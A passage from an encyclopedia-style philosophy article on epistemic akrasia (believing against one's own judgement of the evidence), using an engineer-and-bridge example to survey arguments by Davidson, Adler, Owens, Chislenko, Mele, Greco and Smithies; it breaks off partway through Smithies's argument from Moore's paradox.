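# Epistemic Akrasia: Believing and Acting Against One's Own Judgement of the Evidence

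## What is epistemic akrasia?

Epistemic akrasia is a mismatch between what a person believes and what they judge the evidence to support. A person may decide that the evidence does not support a claim and believe it anyway, or decide that the evidence does support it and still not believe it. In philosophy, the term covers only this gap between judgement and belief. Failing to act on a belief one already has is a different failure, though people often confuse the two because both look from the outside like ignoring what one knows.

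Akrasia in action is a much older subject than epistemic akrasia. The Greek word *akrasia* means a lack of mastery, and translators usually render it as "incontinence" or "weakness of will". In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates challenges the common opinion that a man can know what is best and still be led away from it by passion, pleasure or fear. He argues that nearby pleasures, like nearby objects, look larger than they are, so the man who gives in has measured badly. Plato's Socrates therefore holds that what most people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and he concludes that no one willingly pursues what he thinks is bad. Pasnau accepts that Socrates probably did deny akrasia but finds no argument in the dialogue against akrasia in general. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objected that the Socratic view conflicts with experience, but he partly agreed with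 it. He argued that a man can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does, and that passion puts people in a similar condition. Aristotle therefore thought Socrates was right that passion does not overpower knowledge in the full sense.

Much of the modern discussion starts from a 1970 paper by Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his definition: a person acts incontinently in doing *b* if she does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *a*. This is practical akrasia, or intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what it would be best to do. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier but thinking the mousse the better dessert overall, does not meet the last condition,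 because she acts against one consideration but in line with her overall judgement.

Davidson's definition does not concern evidence, but Aristotle had already compared belief with action. He wrote that when a person combines a general premise with a particular one, the mind must accept the conclusion in theoretical matters, and the person must act on it at once in practical matters. If people can fail to act on a practical conclusion, perhaps they can also fail to accept a theoretical one.

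### The two forms

Suppose an engineer has a week of strain gauge readings showing that a road bridge is unsafe. She works through them properly and judges them decisive. She has also driven over the bridge every morning for twelve years, and when she looks at it she believes it is safe.

This is the form of epistemic akrasia that philosophers discuss most. Sinhababu, in *Rational epistemic akrasia for the ambivalent pragmatist*, defines it as holding a belief despite judging it unjustified or irrational. Shatz (2021), in *Skepticism, Revisionary Metaphysics, and Why Epistemic Akrasia May Be Good for You*, expresses the akratic person's thought as "p, but my evidence does not support p". Luzon gives the most general definition in *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, where a person is akratic whenever she believes something and also believes that it lacks justification, rationality,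 evidential support or permissibility for her. These are different notions, but the differences don't matter in the bridge case.

In the other form, a person fails to form the belief she thinks the evidence supports. The engineer judges the readings to be decisive evidence that the bridge is unsafe, but forms no belief about whether it is. She would agree with every line of the analysis and still say that she hasn't made up her mind. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen calls this "omissive akrasia", a term he takes from a talk by David Alexander, and contrasts it with "commissive" akrasia, in which someone holds a belief she judges irrational. He then sets the omissive form aside, as much of the literature does. But the omissive form is more important for warnings, because a warning offers people grounds for a belief they don't yet have, and the obvious way for it to fail is that they never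 form that belief. Few readers who found the engineer's report convincing would probably believe the opposite. It is easier to imagine them carrying on with no settled view about the bridge.

It is also easy to diagnose the omissive form too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example as an analogy for Davidson's account of action. Hercule Poirot thinks that the clues, on balance, point to Colonel Mustard, but he has not concluded that Mustard did it, perhaps because he wants more evidence. Poirot is not akratic, because he does not judge that the evidence is strong enough to settle the question. The engineer would be in the same position if she thought the readings worrying but wanted a second survey. She is akratic only if she judges that the readings are already enough and still does not believe what they show.

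She does not contradict herself outright in either form. Her judgement is a belief about her evidence, while the belief she holds or lacks is about the bridge. "The bridge is safe" and "my evidence does not support the claim that the bridge is safe" could both be true, since evidence sometimes misleads. This is why the state is more puzzling than believing both that the bridge is safe and that it is unsafe. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be in this state, and Antill notes that some have used its alleged absence as grounds for doubting that people exercise agency over their beliefs at all.

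### Three places where the route from evidence to conduct can break

Between the gauges and the engineer's behaviour there are several steps, and epistemic akrasia is a failure at only one of them.

She may misread the evidence. Perhaps she confuses two units, or mistakes a real shift in the strain for noise, and so judges that the readings show a sound bridge. She then believes that the bridge is safe. Her belief is wrong, and she may deserve blame for careless work, but the belief is not akratic because it agrees with her judgement. She needs someone to check her analysis.

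Someone may correctly read the evidence that a bridge is unsafe, judge it decisive, and still believe the bridge is safe or have no view. This gap between judgement and belief is the akratic break. Checking the analysis won't help, because they already accept the result, and more readings of the same kind would only give them more to accept. Aristotle records that people applied the proverb "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" to the practical case, in which someone acts against their own judgement.

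She may instead believe that the bridge is unsafe and still drive across it. Her belief then follows her judgement of the evidence, but her action doesn't follow her belief. This need not be practical akrasia, because a belief about the bridge is not a judgement about what to do. If she is taking a badly injured passenger to a hospital on the far bank and the next crossing is forty minutes away, she may judge that driving across is best, all things considered. In that case she acts as she judges. She is practically akratic if she judges that the detour would be better, knows that she could take it, and crosses anyway to save ten minutes. Weakness of will is only one possible explanation of why people accept a conclusion and then do nothing about it.

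A bystander sees a car on a bad bridge in all of these cases. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the driver's conduct also shows something about her judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a person who could have taken the detour and didn't cannot genuinely have judged that she ought to take it. According to the entry, this is hard to reconcile with ordinary life, in which people do seem to choose options they sincerely think worse. That objection seems right. But if Hare is wrong, we can't tell which step failed from a person's actions alone. We also need independent evidence of what she judged and what she believed.

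### Evidence about the bridge and evidence about the engineer

The strain readings are *first-order evidence* because they bear directly on whether the bridge is safe. The engineer can also have evidence about how well she has reasoned from the readings. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, defines *higher-order evidence* as evidence about whether one's reasoning on a question was sound, which bears on the question only indirectly.

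Christensen's example of a medical resident also works for the bridge. Suppose the engineer has correctly calculated that the bridge is unsafe. A colleague then points out that she has been awake for thirty hours, and she knows she has often made arithmetical slips when tired. Her tiredness has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe, but it gives her reason to doubt that her conclusion is well supported, even though it is. If she accepts the point, judges that her belief is probably unjustified, and still believes that the bridge is unsafe, she is epistemically akratic, although her belief is true and the readings support it. Akrasia is a relation between a person's attitudes, so identifying it does not tell us which attitude is mistaken. In the earlier version of the story it was her belief, and here it is her judgement about that belief.

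Philosophers also distinguish two senses of "justified". A person has *propositional justification* for a claim when she has good enough reason to believe it, whether or not she does. She has *doxastic justification* when she believes it on the basis of that reason. Once the engineer has the readings, she has propositional justification for believing that the bridge is unsafe. If she believes it only because she dislikes the contractor, she lacks doxastic justification. She also lacks it in the omissive case, where she never forms the belief. The distinction raises two questions about akrasia. One is whether a person could have good reason for both halves of an akratic combination, and the other is whether she could hold both on the basis of good reasons.

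The discussion so far has treated belief as all or nothing. Many philosophers work instead with *credence*, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. The commissive engineer might have a credence of 0.95 that the bridge is safe while being highly confident that her evidence warrants a much lower one. Now suppose the readings support a 10 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse this year, and her credence in a collapse is 0.1. She does not believe that the bridge will collapse, but she is not akratic, because her confidence matches what she takes the evidence to support. A 10 per cent chance of collapse is still ample reason to close a bridge. Someone who accepts a warning about an unlikely disaster and says "I don't think it will happen" may be in the same position.

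### The enkratic principle

The *enkratic principle* is the claim that rationality forbids epistemic akrasia. The name comes from *enkrateia*, the self-mastery that Aristotle contrasted with akrasia. The principle is appealing because the akratic engineer is failing by her own standards. Luzon asks what she could sensibly think about her situation, and whether she should congratulate herself on being lucky enough to believe the truth without any good reason.

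Versions of the requirement against epistemic akrasia differ in how much they forbid. Christensen states a deliberately weak version, on which the most rational response to a situation never includes both high credence in a claim and high credence that such confidence is irrational in that situation. This does not rule out omissive akrasia. Sinhababu quotes a broader version from Michael Titelbaum, on which no situation rationally permits holding an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. If suspending judgement counts as an attitude, Titelbaum's version also rules out an engineer's suspending judgement about the bridge while thinking that her evidence forbids her to.

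Greco (2014), in *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia*, points out that if akrasia is always irrational, then a certain kind of justified false belief cannot exist. If the tired engineer's belief about the bridge is justified, and so is her judgement that it is unjustified, then that judgement is a justified false belief about what she ought to believe. People seem able to have justified false beliefs about any other subject, so it is hard to see why this one should be an exception. Lasonen-Aarnio describes the same tension as a conflict between enkratic requirements and the idea that a person should believe what her evidence supports. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, go further and offer several families of counterexamples to the claim that akrasia is always irrational.

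Even people who accept the principle can mean two different things by it, which differ in logical scope. Let *B* stand for "she believes the bridge is safe" and *J* for "she judges that her evidence does not support this".

- *Wide scope:* rationality requires that not both *B* and *J*.
- *Narrow scope:* if *J*, then rationality requires that not *B*.

The wide-scope reading prohibits combining a belief with the judgement that it is unsupported, so the engineer can comply by giving up either one. The narrow-scope reading requires her to give up the belief. This does not follow from the wide-scope reading and the fact that she judges her belief unsupported, because she could still comply with the wide-scope requirement by revising that judgement. As Agolli stresses, philosophers who agree that akratic combinations are irrational disagree about which attitude the person should give up. On the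 practical side, Hinchman (2012) describes a parallel requirement not to judge that one ought to do something while failing to choose or intend it, as part of a conception of rationality as the avoidance of incoherent combinations of attitudes.

Each reading has an awkward consequence. On the narrow-scope reading, an engineer who wrongly accepts that she was too tired to calculate has to drop a true and well-supported belief that the bridge is unsafe. On the wide-scope reading, an engineer who is fond of the bridge can meet the requirement by persuading herself that strain gauges are never reliable. Her attitudes are then coherent, but the bridge is no safer. Someone who wants to escape a warning can often achieve coherence this easily. For the omissive form, the narrow-scope rule requires the engineer to form the belief that she judges her evidence to support, while she can again satisfy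 the wide-scope rule by talking herself out of that judgement.

### What epistemic akrasia is not

That last engineer is closer to self-deception than to akrasia. Accounts of self-deception vary, but in a typical case a person wants something to be true, and the desire biases her reading of the evidence until the evidence seems to allow it. Her judgement and belief then agree, because the desire has distorted both. The akratic engineer, by contrast, can tell you what the readings show and what she believes, and she can see that the two don't match.

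An engineer who never opened the file is ignorant rather than akratic, because she has no judgement of the evidence for her belief to conflict with. An engineer who says all the right words may also lack such a judgement. Aristotle remarks that people in the grip of passion can recite the verses of Empedocles, much as beginners string words together before they understand them. Hare made a related point that a speaker who says someone "ought" to do something may mean only that most people, or the recognised authorities, would say so. If the engineer calls the readings "decisive" merely because that is the inspection manual's term for them, she is reporting the manual's standard and has not made the judgement herself.

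People can also reject the standard openly. Aristotle distinguished the incontinent man from the profligate, who deliberately pursues the pleasure of the moment because he thinks one always should. The profligate's epistemic counterpart is an engineer who thinks twelve years of safe crossings count for more than any gauge. Her standard is a bad one, because a slowly failing bridge can carry traffic safely until it falls. But her belief follows from that standard, so the remedy is to argue with her about the standard.

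Finally, the judgement and the belief have to conflict at the same time. If the engineer judges the bridge unsafe on Monday, finds on Tuesday that someone fitted the gauges wrongly, and drives across on Wednesday believing it is safe, she has changed her mind for a reason. A change of mind can also be brief and badly motivated. She might think all week that the detour is the better route, see the traffic at the junction and decide the bridge is better, then regret it by evening. Socrates' explanation in the *Protagoras* fits this case well: what was near looked large, and her judgement changed as a result. When she crossed, she was doing what she then thought best. A person whose action contradicts her earlier statement is therefore not showing akrasia of either kind unless she still held the earlier judgement when she acted.

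## Can people believe against their own judgement of the evidence?

Several philosophers think that nobody can judge the strain readings decisive evidence that the bridge is unsafe and still believe it is safe. Eugene Chislenko disagrees. In *The puzzle of akratic belief* (2022), he calls this state possible and widespread, but admits that it puzzles many people in a way that akratic action does not, and that its possibility needs an argument.

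### Three arguments that it is impossible

Most people have decided against another chocolate and gone on wanting it. The chocolate would still taste good, and their decision doesn't change that. Susan Hurley, in *Natural Reasons* (1989), argued that evidence does not keep its appeal in this way. Suppose that twelve years of safe crossings suggest that the bridge is sound, while the strain readings suggest that it isn't. To find out which is more likely, the engineer has to ask what the crossings and the readings support together. If the answer is that the bridge is unsafe, she has already counted the crossings in reaching it. On Hurley's view, as Campos explains in *Disclaiming Epistemic Akrasia* (2020), she then has no remaining reason to believe that the bridge is sound. In steps:

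1. People can act akratically because the option they judge worse still offers something they want.
2. Akratic belief would need a counterpart to that competing desire: evidence that still favours the rejected conclusion after the person has judged what all her evidence supports.
3. Her judgement has already taken that evidence into account, so it gives her no further reason to believe the rejected conclusion.
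4. Therefore nothing can draw her into believing it, and akratic belief is impossible.

Jonathan Adler reached the same conclusion in *Akratic Believing?* (2002) by asking what happens to a belief when its support goes. Chislenko (2016), in *Intention and Normative Belief*, discusses Adler's example of a colleague, David, whose car is outside a diner. Adler sees the car and concludes that David is inside. Minutes later someone tells him by phone that David is in his office. Adler doesn't go on treating the car as some evidence for the diner. He supposes that David's wife or son drove it there. His argument is roughly this:

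1. A person who judges her evidence good enough to establish a claim thereby believes the claim.
2. The claim and its rival cannot both be true, so she no longer sees anything in favour of the rival.
3. A belief cannot survive once the believer sees that she lacks adequate grounds for it.
4. Therefore she cannot go on believing the rival.

Adler also applied this to people who have no proof that their belief is false. He and Armour-Garb treated "p, but I lack sufficient evidence that p" as a variant of G. E. Moore's "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Moore's sentence is a *Moorean conjunction*, which could be true but is absurd to assert or believe. If Adler is right, the engineer will stop believing the bridge is safe once she notices that she has no adequate grounds for calling it safe, even if no readings prove it unsafe.

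In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2002), David Owens argues that people control what they do by forming a view of what would be best, and that they can defy that view because actions serve many aims. Eating chocolate, for example, serves present pleasure, while refusing it prevents indigestion. A belief, by contrast, has only the aim of being true. This would explain why nobody can come to believe something merely because a stranger offers them a large sum to believe it.

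1. A person is akratic only where she had the control to follow her judgement and failed to exercise it.
2. She has that kind of control only over things that can serve several aims, because defying her judgement means pursuing one aim at the expense of another.
3. Belief serves the single aim of truth.
4. Therefore people lack the control over belief that akrasia requires.

Owens does accept that guessing can be akratic. Someone guessing answers in a quiz may want more from a guess than to get that question right.

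### Does rejected evidence lose its hold?

Hurley's argument depends on what it means for evidence to lose its force. Chislenko separates the weight that evidence ought to have in someone's thinking from the effect it actually has. Once the engineer has weighed her twelve years of crossings, they may deserve no further weight, but it doesn't follow that they stop affecting her. Even people who understand the gambler's fallacy, and so know that earlier tosses are irrelevant, can be inclined to think that heads is due after a coin lands tails six times in a row. Hurley's argument works only if evidence can't persuade someone who thinks it shouldn't, which is the point in dispute.

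This reply takes away Hurley's reason for calling akratic belief impossible. It does not show that the gambler's inclination ever amounts to a belief.

Neil Levy tried to supply actual cases in *Epistemic Akrasia and the Subsumption of Evidence* (2004). He accepts that the view he attributes to Adler, Owens and Hurley fits a range of everyday reasoning, but he thinks it is false of controversial subjects. A philosopher can hold a theory of free will wholeheartedly and admit that some cases still count against it. Chislenko replies that such a philosopher probably doesn't regard her evidence as conclusive, so she isn't a counterexample to a claim about conclusive evidence. He does agree with Levy that conclusive evidence need not explain everything away. A jury can convict beyond reasonable doubt while conceding that the defendant once showed the victim some kindness. But Levy's cases show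 only that opposing evidence can keep some weight. Neither the jury nor the philosopher is akratic, because each believes what they judge the evidence to support.

The obvious reply to Adler is that some beliefs persist after their grounds are gone. Borgoni, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Mental Agency*, thinks Adler has at most described how beliefs ought to respond to evidence, since an account of how they do respond has to allow for beliefs that resist it. Campos makes the same point using Adler's own comparison of practical reasoning to poker, where the best hand wins, and reasoning about facts to rummy, where only the right sequence wins. If Adler's rule for reasoning about facts describes what people always do, hasty and careless reasoners are counterexamples, and if it prescribes what people should do, they can break it.

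Adler's first step also threatens the possibility of omissive akrasia. If judging the evidence sufficient were the same as believing, nobody could do the first without the second. But as Chislenko remarks, few of us would say that believing grass is green is the same as taking the best evidence to support it. The engineer has to get from a judgement about her readings to a belief about the bridge, and Adler gives no reason why she could never fail to do so. Hurley's argument doesn't apply to this case, because a person who forms no belief needs no leftover evidence to draw her towards one.

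The appeal to Moore's paradox is weaker than it looks. Chislenko points out that an akratic person need not combine her two beliefs into a single absurd thought. Even if she does, the thought differs from Moore's. Owens, who agrees with Adler that akratic belief is impossible, says that "I believe Jones is innocent, but on insufficient evidence" is not equivalent to "I believe Jones is innocent, but he is guilty". Only the second speaker says that her own belief is false. Chislenko adds that people may sometimes believe even thoughts of the second kind. For example, a patient in therapy may conclude from her own anger that she believes her father betrayed her, while also thinking that he did not.

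### Does akrasia require control over belief?

Owens concludes that no one can "freely and deliberately form the belief" when she thinks the evidence sufficient to refute it. This is narrower than the claim that nobody can believe against the evidence as she sees it. The engineer has believed for twelve years that the bridge is safe, and her analysis of the readings has failed to dislodge that belief, so she did not form it in the way Owens rules out. Sinhababu and Luzon's definition of epistemic akrasia doesn't require control over the belief. The engineer can therefore be epistemically akratic even if Owens is right, though her state would then be a poor counterpart to weakness of will.

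Borgoni wants to keep more of the parallel with action. For her, epistemic akrasia requires knowingly holding a belief one judges epistemically wrong, and this must be a failure of rationality analogous to ordinary akrasia. On her account, people are agents of their beliefs even though they don't choose them. When someone examines one of their beliefs and finds it defective, that assessment ought to change the belief. In the akratic person it doesn't, which Borgoni calls a failure of mental agency.

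Kearl (2023) gives a more detailed account of control without choice in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*. Kearl imagines Tia, who draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last ball is black. She controls her thinking because it is guided by a conditional belief that if the first 99 were black, the last one is too. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but a blow from a hammer makes him confident about the last one, so his confidence merely happens to him. Kearl's account challenges Owens's assumption that control requires a choice among aims, since Tia has no aims to choose between. It gives less support to the idea that the akratic engineer controls her belief. She also has a conditional belief (if the readings look like this, the bridge is unsafe), but she continues to believe the bridge is safe in spite of it, which makes her look more like Ham than Tia. A further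 argument is needed to show that akratic beliefs are under the believer's control.

Campos accepts that Owens and Bernard Williams, who argued that nobody can believe at will because beliefs aim at truth, succeed against akrasia of full belief. In response to Owens, she proposes that epistemic akrasia can also involve guessing, accepting, supposing and other intellectual attitudes. In one of her examples, Helen is waiting for news of an operation when a fortune teller tells her that it is going well. Helen knows that this is no evidence but comes to believe the claim anyway. Campos allows that a critic may say Helen has only accepted the claim for comfort, or is acting as if it were true, but thinks that this would still be a kind of epistemic akrasia. That may be so, but it would no longer be belief against one's judgement of the evidence. Her dissertation, *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic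 inefficacy*, also moves away from such belief. It describes a neighbouring vice, an inability to get the intended results from one's thinking, which she says is not strictly the same problem as weakness of will.

### Cases

If none of the three arguments rules out akratic belief, the next question is whether anyone has described a convincing case of it. Campos reports that John Heil, Amélie Rorty and Alfred Mele are among those who think it pervasive. Heil called the state "doxastic incontinence" in 1984. Rorty's *Akratic Believers* (1983) has the longest list of cases, including a man committed to equality who calls women "chicks", a painter turned military commander who looks at a battlefield as a composition, and a scientific community that follows comfortable procedures it regards as irresponsible.

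Chislenko thinks that most of these people are not believing against their judgement. The first man's choice of words is not a belief, and neither is the commander's way of looking. The scientists' inquiry is an activity, so their failing is practical. Rorty wanted akratic beliefs to be voluntary, so she chose examples of voluntary activities that lead to beliefs. This objection seems right, because her examples are cases of practical akrasia in intellectual settings.

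Campos offers a historical case that has a similar weakness. The British police concluded from Timothy Evans's confession that he had murdered his wife, and he was hanged. His neighbour, John Christie, later confessed to killing her. Campos supposes that the officers accepted the general principle that such conclusions need a broader investigation, and reached this one fully aware that they had not done that investigation. But the officers may have violated the standards of their profession because they thought a confession was enough. In that case they misjudged their evidence, and their belief followed that judgement.

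Wilma, from Mele's *Incontinent Believing* (1986), is a much better case. She judges that there is very strong evidence that her twelve-year-old son has been experimenting with narcotics. She also judges that it would be better for her to believe it, though it would be painful, because otherwise she may fail to give him the guidance he needs. She still believes that he has not been using drugs. Adler answered that something other than evidence sustains her belief, so she has merely failed to behave as a normal believer. Campos replies that nobody required an akratic belief to rest on evidence. Campos is right about this, since the akratic person's problem is that something else sustains the belief.

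Wilma's story is coherent, which counts against the view that akratic belief is inconceivable. But Mele stipulates both that she believes Basil doesn't use drugs and that she judges the evidence to show he does. A sceptic could say instead that Wilma believes Basil uses drugs and can't bear to say so, or that she has decided to treat him as innocent. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know more about her, such as whether she still leaves cash lying about and whether she would be surprised to find a syringe.

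Chislenko's own case for akratic belief starts from the ways in which we ordinarily tell what people believe. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, an artful deceiver whose warmth makes us think, although we know better, that we can rely on him. Chislenko lists five marks of belief:

- sensitivity to reasons for and against it
- recalling it when it is relevant
- feeling conviction
- reporting it
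- reasoning from it

A belief can lack some of these marks. A person may know that a door opens inwards and still push it the wrong way on every visit, and a depressed person may agree that life is worth living without feeling any conviction. Someone who lacked all five marks would not have the belief. An akratic person has enough of them to hold both beliefs, although the two interfere with each other. She reasons from Jones's loyalty and plans to lend him money while he is in the room, but broods on his lies and resolves to avoid him once he has gone.

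A sceptic may object that she has changed her mind twice. Chislenko answers that a disposition can exist while something prevents it from showing, just as a fragile glass doesn't always break when someone drops it. Jones's charm may keep her judgement of him from showing without removing it. That is possible, but in Scanlon's example the two beliefs mostly show at different times, so a change of mind explains the same facts. Chislenko's example of Matt, who is afraid of flying, avoids this difficulty. Matt confidently says in the same conversation that he should not believe his plane will crash, and seems to believe that it will. The sceptic has to say instead that Matt is only frightened. His terror alone doesn't show that he believes the plane will crash, because people fear many things that they don't expect to happen. If he also gave away his tickets to a concert next week, the sceptic's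 answer would be harder to accept.

Chislenko's reply therefore does more than the others. It gives a test for both beliefs, and nothing in the test prevents a person from passing it for both at once. Akratic belief is possible on any view that attributes beliefs by a test like this. How common it is depends on how often people like Matt have a belief and not just a fear, and Chislenko is more confident that it is widespread than his examples justify.

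### Divided and fragmented minds

None of this explains how the two beliefs can coexist. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Donald Davidson proposed that the mind has internal divisions. He began from the fact that one person's mental state can cause another person's without being a reason for it. Someone might grow a beautiful flower to draw a neighbour into the garden. If the neighbour comes in to see the flower, the gardener's wish has caused the visit, but it was not the neighbour's reason for coming. Davidson thought that something similar could happen within one person if parts of her mind were separate enough. The engineer's wish for a short drive to work might sustain her belief in the bridge without being evidence for it.

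Davidson also thought that a person could irrationally hold two contradictory beliefs but could not believe a contradiction. An internal division would keep the first from turning into the second. Borgoni notes that Davidson was mainly interested in self-deception. An akratic person has to be aware of the conflict, so the division in her mind can't be complete. In Borgoni's own example, Ian has a stubborn belief that he knows to be false. He can reason about the belief but can't use it as a premise. The example resembles phantom limb syndrome, but Borgoni warns that feeling a missing limb does not imply believing that one has it, so Ian's belief, like Wilma's, is a stipulation. Borgoni also rejects delusions as ready-made examples. Patients with Capgras syndrome claim that an impostor has replaced someone they love, but they do not usually judge that claim to be defective.

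In *A puzzle about epistemic akrasia*, Greco proposes that an akratic person's mind is fragmented, with separate belief-forming systems, one linguistic and one not, that reach conflicting answers to the same question. The engineer concludes that the bridge is unsafe when she reasons in words and figures, but after twelve years of driving across it, another part of her mind treats it as solid. Greco thinks this conflict is also what makes akrasia irrational. Borgoni agrees that akrasia involves some mental division, but denies that both attitudes concern the same question, since one is about the bridge and the other is about a belief.

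Philosophers use fragmentation for much more than akrasia. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends it for any case in which someone can use information for some purposes but not others. The engineer might give the right answer when an inspector asks about load limits, but then plan a picnic that takes her family across the bridge. Egan acknowledges that it is still unclear how to build such models and how to assess whether a fragmented believer is rational.

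Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. The objection is serious, because if the only evidence for two fragments is that the engineer has two conflicting beliefs, then positing fragments redescribes the conflict without explaining it. Greco's version, a contest between a linguistic and a non-linguistic system, is less exposed to this objection than most, because we can often tell whether someone learned something through language without first asking whether it conflicts with her other beliefs. But it fits fewer cases. It can't account for the tired engineer, who calculates that the bridge is unsafe and then accepts that her calculation is probably unreliable, because she reaches both views by explicit reasoning and no silent, habitual system is involved. Greco has since written about such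 people in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, which concerns uncertainty about what one's own evidence supports.

### Experiments on following a mistaken intuition

Psychologists have studied people who recognise that an intuition is wrong and follow it anyway. In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), Denes-Raj and Epstein offered participants money for drawing a red jelly bean and let them choose which bowl to draw from. Participants often preferred a bowl with more red beans to one with better odds, for example seven in a hundred over one in ten. They said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

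Choosing the large bowl is compatible with at least three states of mind, though it looks like the engineer's condition. A participant is epistemically akratic if she believes that the large bowl gives her a better chance while judging that the numbers show the opposite. She is practically akratic if she believes that her chance is worse, judges that the small bowl would be the better choice, and reaches for the large one anyway. She is not akratic at all if she enjoys the sight of all those red beans and thinks the pleasure worth the cost, which averages three cents a draw for a one-dollar prize. Her remark about feeling that she had a better chance is only slight evidence for the first interpretation. The large bowl may feel luckier to her even if she doesn't believe it is, just as a stick in water looks bent to people who have no doubt that it is straight.

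Jane Risen's account of such behaviour, in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), distinguishes detecting an error from correcting it. People can notice that an intuition is mistaken and let it stand, which she calls acquiescence. Walco and Risen provided evidence in 2017 that people do sometimes follow an intuition they recognise as wrong. This challenges the assumption that recognising a mistake automatically removes its influence. The evidence counts against Adler only if these people still believe the intuition, and they may only be acting on it.

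Research on "moral dumbfounding" has the opposite gap. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that people hold on to a moral judgement, such as that a harmless act of incest is wrong, even when they can't give any reason for it. These participants do appear to believe what they say. But akrasia also requires them to think they *should not* hold the judgement, and Chislenko points out that the experimenters lack consistent reports of this. Borgoni, however, knows of no empirical data supporting the claim that people can't hold a belief while judging it epistemically wrong.

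An experiment on epistemic akrasia would need to measure a person's belief and their judgement of the evidence at the same time. That is hard to do with jelly beans. If the experimenter asks participants how likely they are to win from each bowl, they will probably calculate and report the percentages, so their answers will again reflect their judgement of the evidence. The experimenter would have to measure their belief less directly, for example by how surprised they are when they lose.

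## Why does Smithies hold that akratic belief is always irrational?

Matt says that he shouldn't believe his plane will crash, but he seems to believe it anyway. In *Moore’s Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, Declan Smithies (2012) argues that this combination is always irrational. Most people would call Matt irrational, but they might expect exceptions, such as someone whose unusual evidence made both beliefs reasonable. Smithies rules these out because he holds that a person who has good enough reason to believe something always has good enough reason to believe that she does, and that a person who lacks it always has good enough reason to believe that she lacks it. No evidence could then justify both a belief and the judgement that one shouldn't hold it.

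### The accessibility thesis

Smithies is concerned with propositional justification, which a person can have for a claim she doesn't believe. She has it when believing the claim is, all things considered, more reasonable for her than disbelieving it or withholding belief. A person who withholds belief is disposed to judge that the question is open. Someone who has never heard of the engineer's bridge doesn't believe that it is unsafe, but she isn't withholding belief either, because she has no such disposition.

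Smithies assumes that a person always has justification for exactly one of these attitudes towards any given claim.

Let *p* stand for any claim, *Jp* for "she has justification to believe *p*", and *JJp* for "she has justification to believe that she has justification to believe *p*". The *accessibility thesis* has a positive and a negative half:

- *Jp* if and only if *JJp*.
- not-*Jp* if and only if *J*(not-*Jp*).

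Each half combines two one-way claims. If *p* is "the bridge is unsafe", the four claims are:

- *Positive self-intimation* (if *Jp*, then *JJp*): if the engineer has justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, she has justification to believe that she has it.
- *Negative self-intimation* (if not-*Jp*, then *J*(not-*Jp*)): if she lacks that justification, she has justification to believe that she lacks it.
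- *Positive infallibility* (if *JJp*, then *Jp*): if she has justification to believe that she has it, then she does have it.
- *Negative infallibility* (if *J*(not-*Jp*), then not-*Jp*): if she has justification to believe that she lacks it, then she does lack it.

Smithies accepts that justification works differently for beliefs about what one ought to believe than for beliefs about other subjects. A bridge can be unsafe when nobody has any reason to think so, and an engineer can have excellent reason to condemn a bridge that is sound. Greco's puzzle was why people should be able to have justified false beliefs about everything except what they ought to believe.

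The two infallibility claims are enough to show that akrasia is always irrational, because they imply that at least one of the akratic person's attitudes lacks justification. Suppose the engineer believes that the bridge is safe and judges that she has no justification for believing it. If she had justification for that judgement, it would be true by negative infallibility, so she would have no justification for the belief. In the omissive form, she judges that she has justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, but withholds belief. If she had justification for that judgement, it would be true by positive infallibility, so she ought to believe that the bridge is unsafe instead of withholding.

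Which attitude she should give up depends on her evidence. This helps with the case of the engineer who is fond of the bridge and restores coherence by persuading herself that strain gauges are never reliable. This satisfies the wide-scope enkratic principle. But if the readings are decisive, she still has justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe and that the readings justify this belief, so on Smithies's view she now has two unjustified attitudes instead of one.

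### The argument from Moore's paradox

Anyone who thinks that evidence about our evidence can mislead us, like evidence about anything else, will reject the infallibility claims. Smithies defends them by appeal to Moore's paradox, the problem of explaining what is wrong with asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe it" even though the sentence isn't contradictory.

The rules of conversation can't be the whole explanation, because, as Sydney Shoemaker observed, silently believing such a thing is as bad as saying it. Smithies therefore looks for the fault in the combination of beliefs, and finds the same fault in four Moorean conjunctions about justification:

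- "*p*, and I do not have justification to believe *p*."
- "*p*, and it is an open question whether I have justification to believe *p*."
- "I have justification to believe *p*, and *p* is false."
- "I have justification to believe *p*, and it is an open question whether *p*."

Adler used a statement much like the first of these to argue that nobody can be akratic. Smithies needs only the weaker claim that believing such things is irrational. In *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, he doubts that any claim is too absurd for a person to believe, since patients with Cotard's syndrome believe that they are dead. Chislenko points out that an akratic person need not join her two beliefs into a single thought. Smithies replies that joining them makes the irrationality more glaring, but she doesn't escape criticism by keeping them apart.

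Smithies argues for each of the four one-way claims by supposing that it is false and deriving an absurdity. This is his argument for positive infallibility, applied to the bridge:

1. Suppose that the engineer has justification to believe that she has justification to believe the bridge is unsafe, but that she lacks justification to believe it is unsafe.
2. Some attitude to the claim that the bridge is unsafe must be justified. Since belief isn't, it must be withholding or disbelief.
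3. If it is withholding, she has justification for both parts of "I have justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, but it is an open question whether it is".
4. Nobody can rationally hold those two attitudes together.
5. Nobody can have justification for each of two attitudes that she can't rationally hold together.
6. So withholding can't be the justified attitude. Disbelief can't be either, because "I have justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, but it is safe" is just as irrational.
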